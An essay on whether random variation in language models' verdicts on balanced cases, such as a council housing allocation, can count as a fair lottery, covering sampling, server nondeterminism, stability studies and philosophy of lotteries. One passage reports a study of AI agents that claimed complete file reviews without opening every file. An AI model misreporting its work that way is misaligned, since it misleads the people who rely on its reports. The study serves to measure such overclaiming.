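# Random variation in AI verdicts on balanced cases: when it can count as a fair lottery

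## The defence, and how a model comes to give different verdicts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually rely on random draws to write their answers, so asking a model the same question twice will usually produce two different wordings. On hard questions, the model's verdict about which side should prevail or which act is right can change as well. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, repeatedly gave leading models identical legal disputes and got opposite winners on some of them. One defence of such variation is that it does no harm, and may even be fair, when the reasons on the two sides balance. On this view, a coin toss would be fair in such a case, and the model's randomness serves the same purpose.

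Suppose a council has one free place in supported housing, and two applicants, Ana and Ben, rank equal under every criterion the council uses. An official pastes both files into a model and asks who should get the place. The reply names Ana and gives several confident paragraphs about the urgency of her situation. The official sends exactly the same text again, and this time the reply names Ben, with equally confident paragraphs. Since the two rank equal, neither explanation can contain a reason that really separates them, so both go beyond what the files support. If the official acts on the first reply, Ben loses the place. Whether he has a complaint, and what it would be, depends partly on how the model arrived at Ana's name.

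### From scores to a name

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out what happens next. A formula known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

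p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / ( exp(z(1) / T) + exp(z(2) / T) + … + exp(z(K) / T) )

Here z(i) is the score of token i, K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Dividing the scores by a smaller T widens the gaps between them.

Imagine that the reply has to begin with a name, and that only two tokens have any real prospect: "Ana" with a score of 2.0 and "Ben" with a score of 1.5. The formula then gives these chances:

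| Temperature | "Ana" | "Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |

The applicants are the same in every row. If their two scores were equal, each name would have a 50% chance at any temperature above zero. When the scores differ, the split depends on the temperature, which the operator (whoever runs the system) chose or left at its default. Temperature also changes the split when there are more than two options. In Hydari and Iqbal's worked example with four possible next tokens, the most likely one has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5 and 45% at temperature 2.

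The software then draws a token at random from these probabilities, a step called sampling. It generates a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, any number below 0.62 selects "Ana" and anything above it selects "Ben". The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly when it starts from the same value, called the seed. A run would therefore repeat if the seed, input, model and arithmetic were all held fixed. Some commercial services let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that these services may promise only their best effort at repetition.

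In practice, models usually write out reasons before they name Ana or Ben, and recent reasoning models do so at length. The model computes the scores for each new token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn, so an early draw can influence everything after it. One run might start with Ana's present accommodation and another with Ben's health, and each will tend to continue the line of reasoning it started.

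Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for the points at which this steering happens. They went through an answer written by GPT-3.5 token by token, swapped in other tokens that the model might well have drawn, and had it finish the answer many times from each point. Then they recorded how the spread of final answers changed along the text. In one case the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stayed the most likely until token 34, when the spread collapsed onto a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of these "forking tokens" were punctuation marks or spaces. By the last few tokens, the earlier text had made the outcome nearly certain. The experiment cannot show how often newer models fork, though they still write token by token. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, warn that the long reasoning of newer models may already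 have committed them to a choice before the final answer appears.

The chance that Ana gets the place is thus a sum over a vast number of possible texts:

P(Ana) = the sum, over every reply that ends by naming Ana, of p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × …

Nobody can carry out this sum, because there are too many possible replies. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just twenty tokens. No engineer chose the value of P(Ana), and the operator cannot look it up. The only way to find it is to run the question many times and count the verdicts. The small table above does not carry over to a long reply, because a change of temperature alters the odds at every token, and the combined effect can raise or lower P(Ana).

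### Why runs differ even at temperature zero

An operator might try to end the variation by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Some current models do not allow this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October 2026, can fail with an error if they include a temperature. In a user-forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, developers quote a similar error from OpenAI's models.

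Even where the setting exists, it does not guarantee identical runs. Computers round to a limited number of digits at each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A model computes each score by adding many products, and the software chooses the order of the additions to suit the size of the job.

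Providers process requests that arrive together as a batch, so the size of the job depends partly on other customers. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes an analysis in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab concludes that hosted models give different outputs for the same input mainly because the load on the servers, and hence the batch size, varies. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention two other possible causes. A provider may send the same request to servers whose hardware does arithmetic slightly differently, or may split the work among several processors. They could not tell which cause affected their own tests, because the companies keep the details private.

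Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching. They ran the same texts through a small open model individually, twice, and then in batches of 32. The two individual runs matched exactly. In the batches, the most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at each of those steps the two leading scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Even a small rate per token adds up over a whole answer. When small models solved school mathematics problems with no remedy applied, 53.8% of the answers differed in at least one token between individual and batched runs. Many of those differences may have been trivial, since the figure counts any change.

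They also found that the effect depended on the length of the text. Batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the leading scores at more than half of the steps on texts of 384 tokens, but at none on texts of 512 tokens. An official who sees a system give identical results every time on files of one length has therefore learned little about whether it will do so on files of another length.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty stress that these disturbances are not random in themselves, because the arithmetic for a batch of a given shape repeats exactly. At temperature zero, then, the model makes no random draw between Ana and Ben, and which of them gets the place may depend on how many other people were using the same server at that moment. The near-tie is between the scores of two tokens, which might be "Both" and "The", so it isn't evidence of who has the better case for a home. Rounding matters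 above temperature zero too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a paper on token probabilities, describes it as a shift in the probabilities themselves, so Ana's odds would vary a little with the server's traffic.

Sampling noise is a convenient name for all variation between runs on identical input, whether from sampling or from these small differences in computation. It does not cover changes in the input. Hydari and Iqbal list many of these, such as when a system fetches different documents, consults its memory of earlier conversations, or queries a database that someone has just updated. If the council's system picked up a new medical report on Ben between the two runs, the model was answering two different questions, and a defence of randomness does not apply. Anyone judging a real system has to rule out such changes first.

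### The defence in four premises

The defence is easier to examine as an argument:

1. Both verdicts are acceptable. A competent and impartial judge could reach either on the reasons available.
2. The reasons do not choose between them.
3. Where reasons do not choose, a fair lottery is a legitimate way to decide.
4. Sampling noise is such a lottery.

Therefore the variation between the verdicts is legitimate.

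Showing that both verdicts are acceptable does not establish premise 2. A competent judge might give Ben the place on one reading of the council's rules even though a closer reading favours Ana. Both verdicts would be acceptable, but the reasons would still favour Ana, and a system that gave Ben the place half the time would not be following them. A case is balanced only if both of the opening premises hold. Testing for this means checking that the reasons leave the choice open, and that the model isn't just giving inconsistent answers to a question that has a right one. The example stipulates that Ana and Ben's case is balanced, which can't be done for real files.

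Premise 3 is about morality, so measuring a model cannot settle it. It depends on what makes a lottery fair and whether anyone owes the parties a lottery. The answers depend largely on whether the parties have claims. A claim is a reason, owed to a particular person, to give that person a good. Ana and Ben each have a claim to the housing place. Two possible opening lines for a poem have no claims, so nobody needs a fair procedure to choose between them. Even when claims compete, institutions can forbid a coin toss. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from the bench after he decided a hard child-custody case by tossing a coin. A defender who extends the premise from housing to courtrooms needs an argument for doing so.

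Whether sampling noise is a fair lottery depends largely on facts about the particular system. The tests are whether Ana and Ben had equal chances, whether anyone told them that chance would play a part and on what terms, whether the first draw stood, and whether an outsider could check that it had. The last two are harder to meet because the official ran the question twice, and anyone who can run it again can also choose which reply to keep.

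### Two conclusions that sound alike

Calling the variation "legitimate" can mean that it wrongs nobody (the weak conclusion) or that it is fair to the parties in the way a lottery is (the strong conclusion).

On the weak conclusion, the council can answer Ben's complaint by telling him that his claim was no better than Ana's, that one of them had to go without, and that it broke no duty to him. It might be able to say the same if the official had picked Ana because he liked the sound of her name. Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, considers a rescuer who can save only one of two people with equal claims, and finds no convincing argument that the rescuer must hold a lottery instead of just picking one. If he is right, the weak conclusion may hold even though sampling noise is not a lottery.

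On the strong conclusion, the council also tells Ben that he had the same chance as Ana. This claim about the system may be false, and Ben can reasonably ask how the council knows it is true. Arguing only that nobody was wronged doesn't answer him, so it doesn't justify calling the outcome fair.

### What counts as a lottery

The strong conclusion depends on premise 4, which depends on how "lottery" is defined. In rational choice theory, any probability distribution over outcomes counts as a lottery. Henning notes that every method of allocating a good would then be a lottery, and he proposes a narrower definition, on which a lottery is a procedure designed to yield particular probabilities. A lottery is fair, in the sense relevant to Ana and Ben, when it gives people with equal claims equal chances.

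In the wide sense of "lottery", sampling noise certainly counts, but so does leaving the decision to an official whose choice depends on whether they enjoyed their lunch. Hardly anyone would accept that as legitimate merely because the applicants were equal. In the narrow sense, the moral premise is far more plausible, but the defender has to show that the noise in this system belongs to a procedure designed to give Ana and Ben particular odds.

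Engineers designed sampling for another purpose, to produce good text. A model that always takes the likeliest token can become repetitive, while one that draws from its whole vocabulary will occasionally pick a very unlikely token. Hydari and Iqbal describe a common compromise called nucleus sampling. The software keeps the smallest group of the likeliest tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and draws only from that group. Gu and colleagues write that current models are built to sample tokens, not actions. When the researchers asked models to choose evenly among several options, the choices were heavily biased.

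A defender can reply that nobody designed coins for lotteries either, since mints make them as money. That is true, but a coin toss is a lottery because people adopt it for its odds. The parties settle on heads for Ana and tails for Ben, with good reason to think that each side comes up about half the time. An operator could in principle treat a model the same way, by measuring how often it names each applicant in balanced cases and using it because the split was even. The official at the council instead wanted a judgement on the merits, took the first reply for one, and discovered only by asking again that chance had played a part.

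## How to tell whether the reasons are balanced

Mixed verdicts can come from at least five situations: an exact tie, parity, incommensurable reasons, reasonable disagreement among judges, and ignorance or error. So when the official ran Ana's and Ben's files twice and got a different name each time, that didn't establish that the case was close. The defence works only if the reasons leave the choice open, which they do in only some of these situations.

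### Five sources of mixed verdicts

In an exact tie, the reasons on each side weigh the same. For example, Ana and Ben might have the same medical priority, live in equally poor conditions and have waited the same number of days. If a lottery is ever a proper way to decide between people, it is proper here.

Real files seldom match so closely. Ana may be sleeping in a friend's kitchen, while Ben has a lung disease that his damp flat makes worse. After careful thought, an official might conclude that neither need is greater, yet doubt that they are exactly equal, as two sums of money can be. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can be on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The two needs are still comparable, since Ana's would clearly be greater if Ben had only a mild cough. The reasons leave the choice open, so a lottery is an option. Its odds need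 more thought than in a tie, because "equal chances for equal claims" does not directly cover claims that are not strictly equal.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described such cases differently. He called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not of equal value either, and he took this to mean that no comparison holds between them. In his view, reasons make each option eligible but do not rank them. A council could use a lottery here too. But if it has never settled how to weigh housing conditions against health, it could instead settle that publicly and apply the answer to everyone. Drawing lots case by case would let it avoid that decision.

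Reasonable disagreement looks similar to balance from outside. One competent judge finds for Ana, and another finds for Ben. Both verdicts are acceptable, but each judge thinks the reasons favour one side, so neither has found a balance. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that many legal questions have two defensible answers, and that institutions appoint judges to decide such questions by their own judgement. If a judge drew lots instead, the parties would not get the judgement they came for. Someone could still propose a lottery between the judges' opinions because the judges have equal standing, but that would not show that Ana's and Ben's claims were balanced.

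The case for treating random variation as a fair lottery is weakest when the variation comes from ignorance or error. The files may omit the fact that would decide the case, or the model may have overlooked a rule. The remedy is to find the fact or correct the mistake, since a draw would give the wrong applicant a chance of the place for no good reason. But if nobody can get the missing fact in time and the rest of the evidence is even, the reasons anyone could act on are tied, and a lottery may be defensible, as it would be in any other tie.

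### The small-improvement test

Philosophers tell a tie from parity by slightly strengthening one of the claims. Suppose Ana's need grows slightly, for example because her journey to a clinic takes an extra half-hour. If her claim was exactly equal to Ben's before, it would now be stronger than his, so the extra half-hour should settle the tie in her favour.

If instead a careful judge considers the half-hour and still finds neither claim stronger, A and B cannot have been equal. If neither was better to begin with, they were either on a par or incommensurable. The test cannot be used to tell which, because on both Chang's account and Raz's, the half-hour may leave the choice open.

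The test is worth running in both directions. If adding the half-hour to Ana's file decides the case for her, but adding it to Ben's leaves Ana level or ahead, she probably had a slight lead at the start. A large addition is also a useful check. If Ana were about to lose her place on the kitchen floor and sleep on the street, her claim should normally win even if the two claims had been on a par, so a judge who still sees no difference may not be weighing the reasons at all.

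The answer also depends on the judge's standard. Suppose the council has a points scheme and each applicant has 70 points. If the half-hour earns Ana one more point, she wins, even if a thoughtful observer would call their needs on a par. The scheme fixes in advance how much each need counts, so it turns parity into a tie that any extra point breaks. If an institution has such a scheme, the judge should use it when running the test, because Ana and Ben applied under it.

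Some philosophers deny that there is anything between a tie and a win for the test to detect. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) turns small improvements against the idea. Suppose that a life in music and a life in law are incomparable, and consider two gambles for two people, each settled by a coin:

- In the first gamble, one person gets music and the other gets law, and the coin decides who gets which.
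- In the second, both get music on heads and both get law on tails.

Each person has the same chances in both gambles. If one person's life in music is then made slightly better in the second gamble, that gamble becomes better for her and stays just as good for the other person, so it seems better overall. Yet none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first gamble, because the improvement is too small to make the outcomes comparable. If a gamble can be better than another only when at least one of its outcomes is better than an outcome of the other, the second gamble is not better, which contradicts the earlier conclusion.

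Anyone who accepts incomparability of this kind must reject one of the argument's premises. If the argument succeeds, an apparent case of parity is really a tie or a ranking that nobody has found. A lottery between Ana and Ben might still be sensible, but the justification would be that the council can't know how they compare.

### What a split in the answers measures

A split in a model's verdicts is neither necessary nor sufficient for the reasons to be balanced. A program that picked a name at random without reading the files would split evenly on every case, including the easy ones, while one that always picked the name that came first alphabetically would never split, even on a perfect tie.

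How useful a split is as evidence of balance depends on how often the model splits when the reasons favour one side. Suppose that 10 of a council's 100 cases are balanced, and that its model gives mixed verdicts on 8 of them. If it also gives mixed verdicts on 18 of the other 90, only 8 of its 26 splits, or 31%, come from balanced cases. An official who sees a split should then conclude that the case is probably not balanced, even though the model splits on most of the balanced cases.

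Researchers often measure the size of a split with binary entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of one of two verdicts, and the result is in bits. Entropy is 1 at p = 0.5, where the verdict is hardest to predict, and 0 when the model always gives the same verdict. It is about 0.47 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so we cannot tell from entropy alone which verdict the model favours. Entropy also depends on the model's settings as well as the case. In the earlier example with one-word answers, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 raises the entropy from 0.84 to 0.99 for the same applicants.

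Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, used this measure on dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car must hit one of two groups, and the model chooses which by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". The researchers tested 32 open models on 9,000 random scenarios, 1,000 for each of nine moral contrasts, such as young against old or more lives against fewer. They started each reply with "Case", read off the probabilities the model gave "1" and "2" as the next token, and used the formula to calculate the entropy of each choice without repeated runs.

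They then separated two quantities. Total entropy is the entropy of the average probability over all scenarios, H(average of p). Conditional entropy is the average of the entropies within each scenario, average of H(p). If a model faces two dilemmas and gives Case 1 a 50% chance in both, each quantity is 1 bit. If it gives Case 1 a 100% chance in the first dilemma and a 0% chance in the second, total entropy is still 1 bit but conditional entropy is 0. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the choice depends on the scenario. An operator who knows only that a system chose each side in half of last year's cases therefore cannot tell whether chance decided any of them.

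Confidence varied more between models than between moral contrasts. Whatever the contrast, most of Google's Gemma models were confident and Meta's Llama models tended to be unsure. People in an earlier survey strongly preferred to save more lives but were quite uncertain whether the car should swerve or carry on, whereas most models were about equally confident on both. So in this experiment, high entropy was better evidence about the model than about the dilemma. The models had to answer in a single token, without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for systems that reason at length.

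Kwon and colleagues also raised the models' total entropy by randomly dropping 5% or 10% of the weights by which a model relates each token to the others. Entropy rose mostly because the choices came to depend more on the scenario. Most of the models also moved closer to human preferences. The researchers caution that more uncertainty can make a system's decisions more variable when it samples its answers, which may be undesirable when the stakes are high.

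Other experiments give the defence more support. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear moral questions, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. But some models were unsure in clear cases, partly because they reacted to the wording, and some, including GPT-4, had definite preferences in ambiguous ones.

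van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Over three runs on identical text, four models disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of the conflicts, and instability was concentrated in the morally ambiguous ones. But on a sample of 200 conflicts, run 15 times each, the average entropy of DeepSeek V3 was nearly four times that of GPT-4.1 (0.157 against 0.043, on a scale where 1 means an even spread over five possible verdicts). The conflicts were the same, so that difference has to come from the models or the way they were run.

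### Five hundred split appeals

Court records can supply hard cases on which experts disagreed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 decisions of the US federal Courts of Appeals in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told o1 to make the two arguments equally strong, to give no hint of who had won, and to change the names so that other models would not recognise the case. Each summary ended by asking which party should prevail.

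They asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the temperature at zero and the other available settings chosen to minimise variation. They counted a model as unstable on a question if its 20 answers included at least one for each party.

| Model | Unstable questions, of 500 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
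| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

They also tested o1 itself, which always ran at temperature 1, on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28%.

A defender can point to a legal expert's review of pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question. The expert found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers "simply weighed arguments or interests differently". In one case, a state had stopped lawyers and treatment centres from using records of criminal charges to advertise by post. The outcome depended on whether the restriction was broader than the state's interest required, and the answer to that varied between runs. None of the three models gave its more frequent answer in more than 60% of runs.

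This is good evidence that both verdicts were acceptable in the pairs the expert read, although Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not say how many pairs there were. It is weaker evidence that the reasons were balanced, because the judges who wrote the majority opinions and the dissents presumably thought the law favoured one side.

The overlap between models suggests the opposite. If a question makes a model unstable because its reasons are balanced, it should make other models unstable too, but the models were mostly unstable on different questions. The correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. All three models were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). Blair-Stanek and Van Durme conclude that most of the instability is specific to each model.

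Still, 24 is twice what chance predicts, so instability seems to depend partly on the question. Those 24 make up 45% of the 53 questions on which Claude was unstable, against an expected 22%, but less than 10% of Gemini's 252. A split from Claude was therefore a better sign than one from Gemini that the other models would split too, partly because Claude split so rarely. The low correlations may also understate how much the models' instability overlaps, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate of stability and rough estimates weaken correlations. Since the temperature was zero, the gap between Claude's 10.6% and Gemini's 50.4% may partly reflect differences between the companies' servers.

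Condensing the cases may also have made them less balanced. Pairs of models agreed with each other on 70–79% of answers, far more often than any of them agreed with the court. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that similar training might explain this, or that the summaries tilted towards one side despite the instructions. If the summaries tilted, many of the questions the models read were not balanced, and a run that went against the tilt was a worse reading of the text.

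### Newer models

The three models in the main experiment date from autumn 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a system in use in 2026. Suttle and Lillis gave 15 split decisions, five of them from the same American set, to newer models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models were sensitive to legally irrelevant changes, such as the order of the arguments. This sensitivity is different from variation on identical text, because the arguments differed from run to run.

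*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the answers that five model families gave with and without written reasoning, taking the majority of three samples each time. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. These results suggest fairly steady verdicts, but a majority verdict doesn't show whether one of the three samples disagreed. Neither experiment replaces a repeat of the 20-run test, which an operator would have to run on its own system and its own kind of case.

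In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) did send identical input to a newer model many times, but on a different sort of question. They had asked AI agents to review large sets of files, and found that many wrote their reports without opening every file. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted these reports into three classes: those that disclosed the unopened files, those that didn't mention them, and those that falsely claimed a complete review. To check the model's reliability, the researchers had it judge each of 774 reports eight times.

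All eight verdicts agreed on 705 reports, or 91.1%. A single verdict matched the most common of the eight 97.7% of the time. Of the 69 reports with mixed verdicts, 43 were on the boundary between leaving out the gap and falsely claiming a complete review. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, one agent wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 files after opening 21, which suggests a full review without quite claiming one.

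This task involves no competing claims, and the splits mostly come from an unclear line between two definitions, so the proper response is to clarify the definitions. A council may face the same problem if its rules give priority to people in "unsuitable" housing and the model gives different verdicts on whether a friend's kitchen qualifies. That split would be a reason to clarify the rule before considering a lottery.

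The 91.1% does not show that newer models are more stable than the ones in the legal experiment, because the task and the number of runs are both different. A verdict that comes out the same way 95% of the time will look unanimous in 66% of sets of eight runs, but in only 36% of sets of 20.

### A procedure for a particular system

Someone who has to judge the defence should first ask a panel of, say, five qualified reviewers to read the same files separately, without seeing the model's answers. Each reviewer should say which side ought to win, whether the opposite verdict would be acceptable, and whether the reasons favour either side at all. The last answer matters most, because a three-to-two vote could come from five people who think the reasons are balanced or from five who each find the case clear.

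Asking the model whether a case is balanced is not a reliable test. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which the stated preferences leave two bundles of options incomparable, so the right answer is that one cannot decide. The two models tested on this task almost never gave that answer, although they correctly answered every matching question that had a definite answer. They did recognise some other kinds of indeterminacy, but an operator cannot assume that its own cases are of a kind the model will recognise.

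The next step is to run the identical files many times through several models from different companies. If only one model's verdicts vary between runs, the cause probably lies in that model. If every model's verdicts vary, the question needs a closer look, because the reasons may be balanced, a rule may be vague or a fact may be missing. Consistent verdicts also need caution, because they can be wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 30 questions about contracts 12 times each. It gave the same answer every time on 20 of them, and four of those 20 answers were wrong.

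Several models also provide fewer independent opinions than there are models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give. The models' answers broadly followed human judgement, but varied less and favoured governments and companies more. If five models all favour the landlord, they may share a leaning that a human panel would not have.

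The last test, for both the panel and the model, is the small-improvement probe. The operator adds a slight need to Ana's file and then, separately, to Ben's, and repeats this with a large need. If the case was a tie, even the slight need should make a model that follows the reasons shift sharply towards the person who has it. If the model's split barely changes, the case may be one of parity, but the model may also have missed the slight need or given it no weight. The large need helps to distinguish these explanations, because a model that stays divided even then is not responding to the reasons.

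A model may pass both parts without having found the claims to be on a par. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied inconsistent choices by seven models on four tasks. They found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than random noise around one ranking. In the council's case, the model might put housing conditions first in some runs and health first in others. It would then treat the case as clear in each run, and a half-hour's extra travel would change few of the verdicts. The model would appear to have found parity while switching between two policies, one of which the council might have rejected. Only the panel's answers can show whether the claims themselves are on a par.

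| What the panel and the probe find | Likely situation | Is the lottery defence available? |
|---|---|---|
| The panel sees neither side as ahead, and a slight addition to either side decides the case | Exact tie | Yes |
| The panel sees neither side as ahead, and only a large addition decides the case | Parity or incommensurable reasons | Yes, unless the institution should first settle which need has priority |
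| The panel divides, and most members think the reasons favour their own side | Reasonable disagreement | Not on the ground of balance |
| The panel asks for a missing fact | Ignorance | Only if nobody can get the fact in time and the other reasons are even |
| The panel agrees on one side, but the model splits | Probably an error by the model | No |
| The panel sees neither side as ahead, but the model always names the same one | A fixed leaning in the model | No, because chance played no part |

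Most institutions can't convene five reviewers for every file, but they can do so for a random sample of past cases on which the model gave mixed verdicts, and count how many the panel considers balanced. If the panel finds 9 in 10 balanced, the operator has some grounds to presume that a similar case with mixed verdicts is balanced too. If it finds only 3 in 10, as in the imaginary council above, most of the applicants who lost a place on a mixed verdict lost it in a case that the reasons could have decided.

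## What makes a lottery fair, and what each account asks of sampling noise

A balanced case does not always call for a lottery. In *Good reasons for losers*, Spiekermann (2021) lists three conditions for a lottery on which most philosophers agree: the good cannot be divided, or dividing it would do too much harm; there are more claims to the good than units of it; and respecting those claims matters more than anything else the decision could achieve, such as producing the most benefit.

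Philosophers disagree about how equal claims must be for a lottery to be fair. George Sher, David Wasserman and Peter Stone reserve lotteries for exactly equal claims, because they treat the draw as a tie-breaker. John Broome, whose 1984 and 1990 papers are the starting point for much of the debate, also allows weighted lotteries, in which a claim twice as strong gets twice the chance. Neither rule quite covers claims that are on a par. Equal odds are the natural choice for them, since nobody can say whose chance should be larger, but that choice needs a separate argument.

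### Verdicts with and without claimants

Ana and Ben's case meets the conditions because the supported-housing place cannot be shared, the council has no second one, and each applicant has a claim to it. Other cases do not meet them. Suppose a model has to say which of two neighbours should pay a £3,000 repair bill, and the reasons balance. The neighbours can pay half each, so there is little reason to hold a draw that makes one of them pay everything. Or suppose that housing Ben would free a hospital bed for somebody else. That is a reason to choose him, but it is not part of his own claim, and the council has to decide whether it outweighs the fairness of a draw.

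Suppose a nurse knows that an earlier diagnosis would have spared her patient his operation. He has not asked about this, and she asks a model whether to tell him. Some runs advise telling him and others advise waiting until he asks. Assume that both verdicts are acceptable and the reasons balance. The patient may have a claim to know and a claim to be spared distress, but both claims are his, and nobody else gains what he loses.

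This matters because fairness, on Broome's theory, is a comparison between people. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, reduces the theory for such cases to one principle, "Treat equal claims equally", and compares equal treatment to equal wealth, which nobody can establish by looking at one person's bank account. A single patient has nobody to be compared with, so deciding by coin toss can treat him neither fairly nor unfairly in this sense. We therefore cannot draw the strong conclusion, however even the odds are.

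The weak conclusion may still hold. If either act is permissible, the nurse wrongs nobody by following whichever verdict she got, and a random verdict may help her get past her indecision. Henning, who doubts that anyone ever owes a lottery, accepts that lotteries can relieve people of hard choices. But this defence doesn't depend on fairness, and it would apply equally well to a model that always advised telling.

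If the hospital uses the model on every ward, there are again patients to compare, and it may tell one and spare another who has an equal claim and is in exactly the same position. Yet nothing is scarce here, because the hospital can tell both or wait for both to ask. A rule would give them the full equality for which a lottery is only a substitute.

Some versions of the nurse's question do have rival claimants. For example, the patient's daughter might have made the diagnostic mistake and asked the nurse to let her tell him herself. Her claim and the patient's then conflict over whether the nurse should tell him. A lottery might be appropriate, though claims so different in kind are more likely to be on a par than equal.

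### Objective chance and epistemic probability

Where there are claimants, the accounts differ over what it means to give them equal chances. Spiekermann distinguishes epistemic probability, which is relative to some body of evidence, such as what one person knows, from objective chance, which, as he uses the term, is relative to the widest evidence that is or could be available. Before a fair coin is tossed, the probability of heads is one half in both senses. Once the coin has landed under a cup, the epistemic probability is still one half for anyone who hasn't looked, but the objective chance is 0 or 1, because someone could lift the cup.

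A model's run can fall on either side of this distinction. The seed determines the software's pseudo-random numbers. If the machine takes a fresh seed from an unpredictable source when the request arrives, nobody could have known the verdict beforehand, and Ana's and Ben's chances were objective. If the operator fixed the seed last year, anyone with the files, the seed and a copy of the system could have run it first and learned who would win, provided the arithmetic gives the same results each time. Ben's objective chance was then 0 or 1, even if he would have estimated it at one half.

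Server load can cause variation in a model's output even at temperature zero. Whether that variation amounts to objective chance depends on how predictable the traffic was and on whether two tokens scored closely enough for rounding to change which one ranked first. If the scores on a file were not that close, the result was certain before the official ran the model.

A chance can also be objective without being equal. If the model names Ana in 62% of runs, Ben has a real but smaller chance of getting the place.

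### Broome: a chance in place of the good

The council cannot satisfy both claims. For Broome, fairness requires only that equal claims get equal satisfaction, so the council could be perfectly fair by leaving the flat empty. That would be a foolish waste, and Broome thinks the benefit of housing someone can outweigh the loss of fairness. Some unfairness is inevitable if the council houses someone, but it can reduce that unfairness by giving each applicant an equal chance, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

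A lottery is therefore second best. Piller gives the example of two children who want different Sunday outings, each of whom would rather stay at home than see the other win a draw. On Broome's theory, the children have a valid point about fairness, but their parents may still have good reason to go out.

The chance stands in for the good, so it seems the chance must be real. Broome says that a candidate can complain if her winning was never "on the cards". Spiekermann applies this to a procedure from the literature that awards the good to whoever has the larger pancreas. Nobody knows whose is larger, so the epistemic probabilities are equal, but the person with the smaller one could never have won. Spiekermann notes that Broome does not explicitly discuss the difference between epistemic probability and objective chance. But the complaint Broome describes is hard to understand if ignorance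 alone can give someone a chance.

Broome also thinks that the fairness of a draw can outweigh fairness in the outcome, so a lottery may be right even when one claim is somewhat stronger. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, calls this a mistake. He gives fairness in the outcome strict priority, so chances matter only when the outcomes are equally fair. The disagreement does not affect the case of Ana and Ben, because their claims are equal.

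The disagreement between Lazenby and Broome matters if a defender finds that a model's odds are uneven and replies that it was running a weighted lottery, with the better chance going to the stronger claim. If Lazenby is right, the council should simply have housed the stronger claimant. Even if Broome is right, the odds would have to follow the strength of the claims, but a model's odds also change with the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with anyone's claim.

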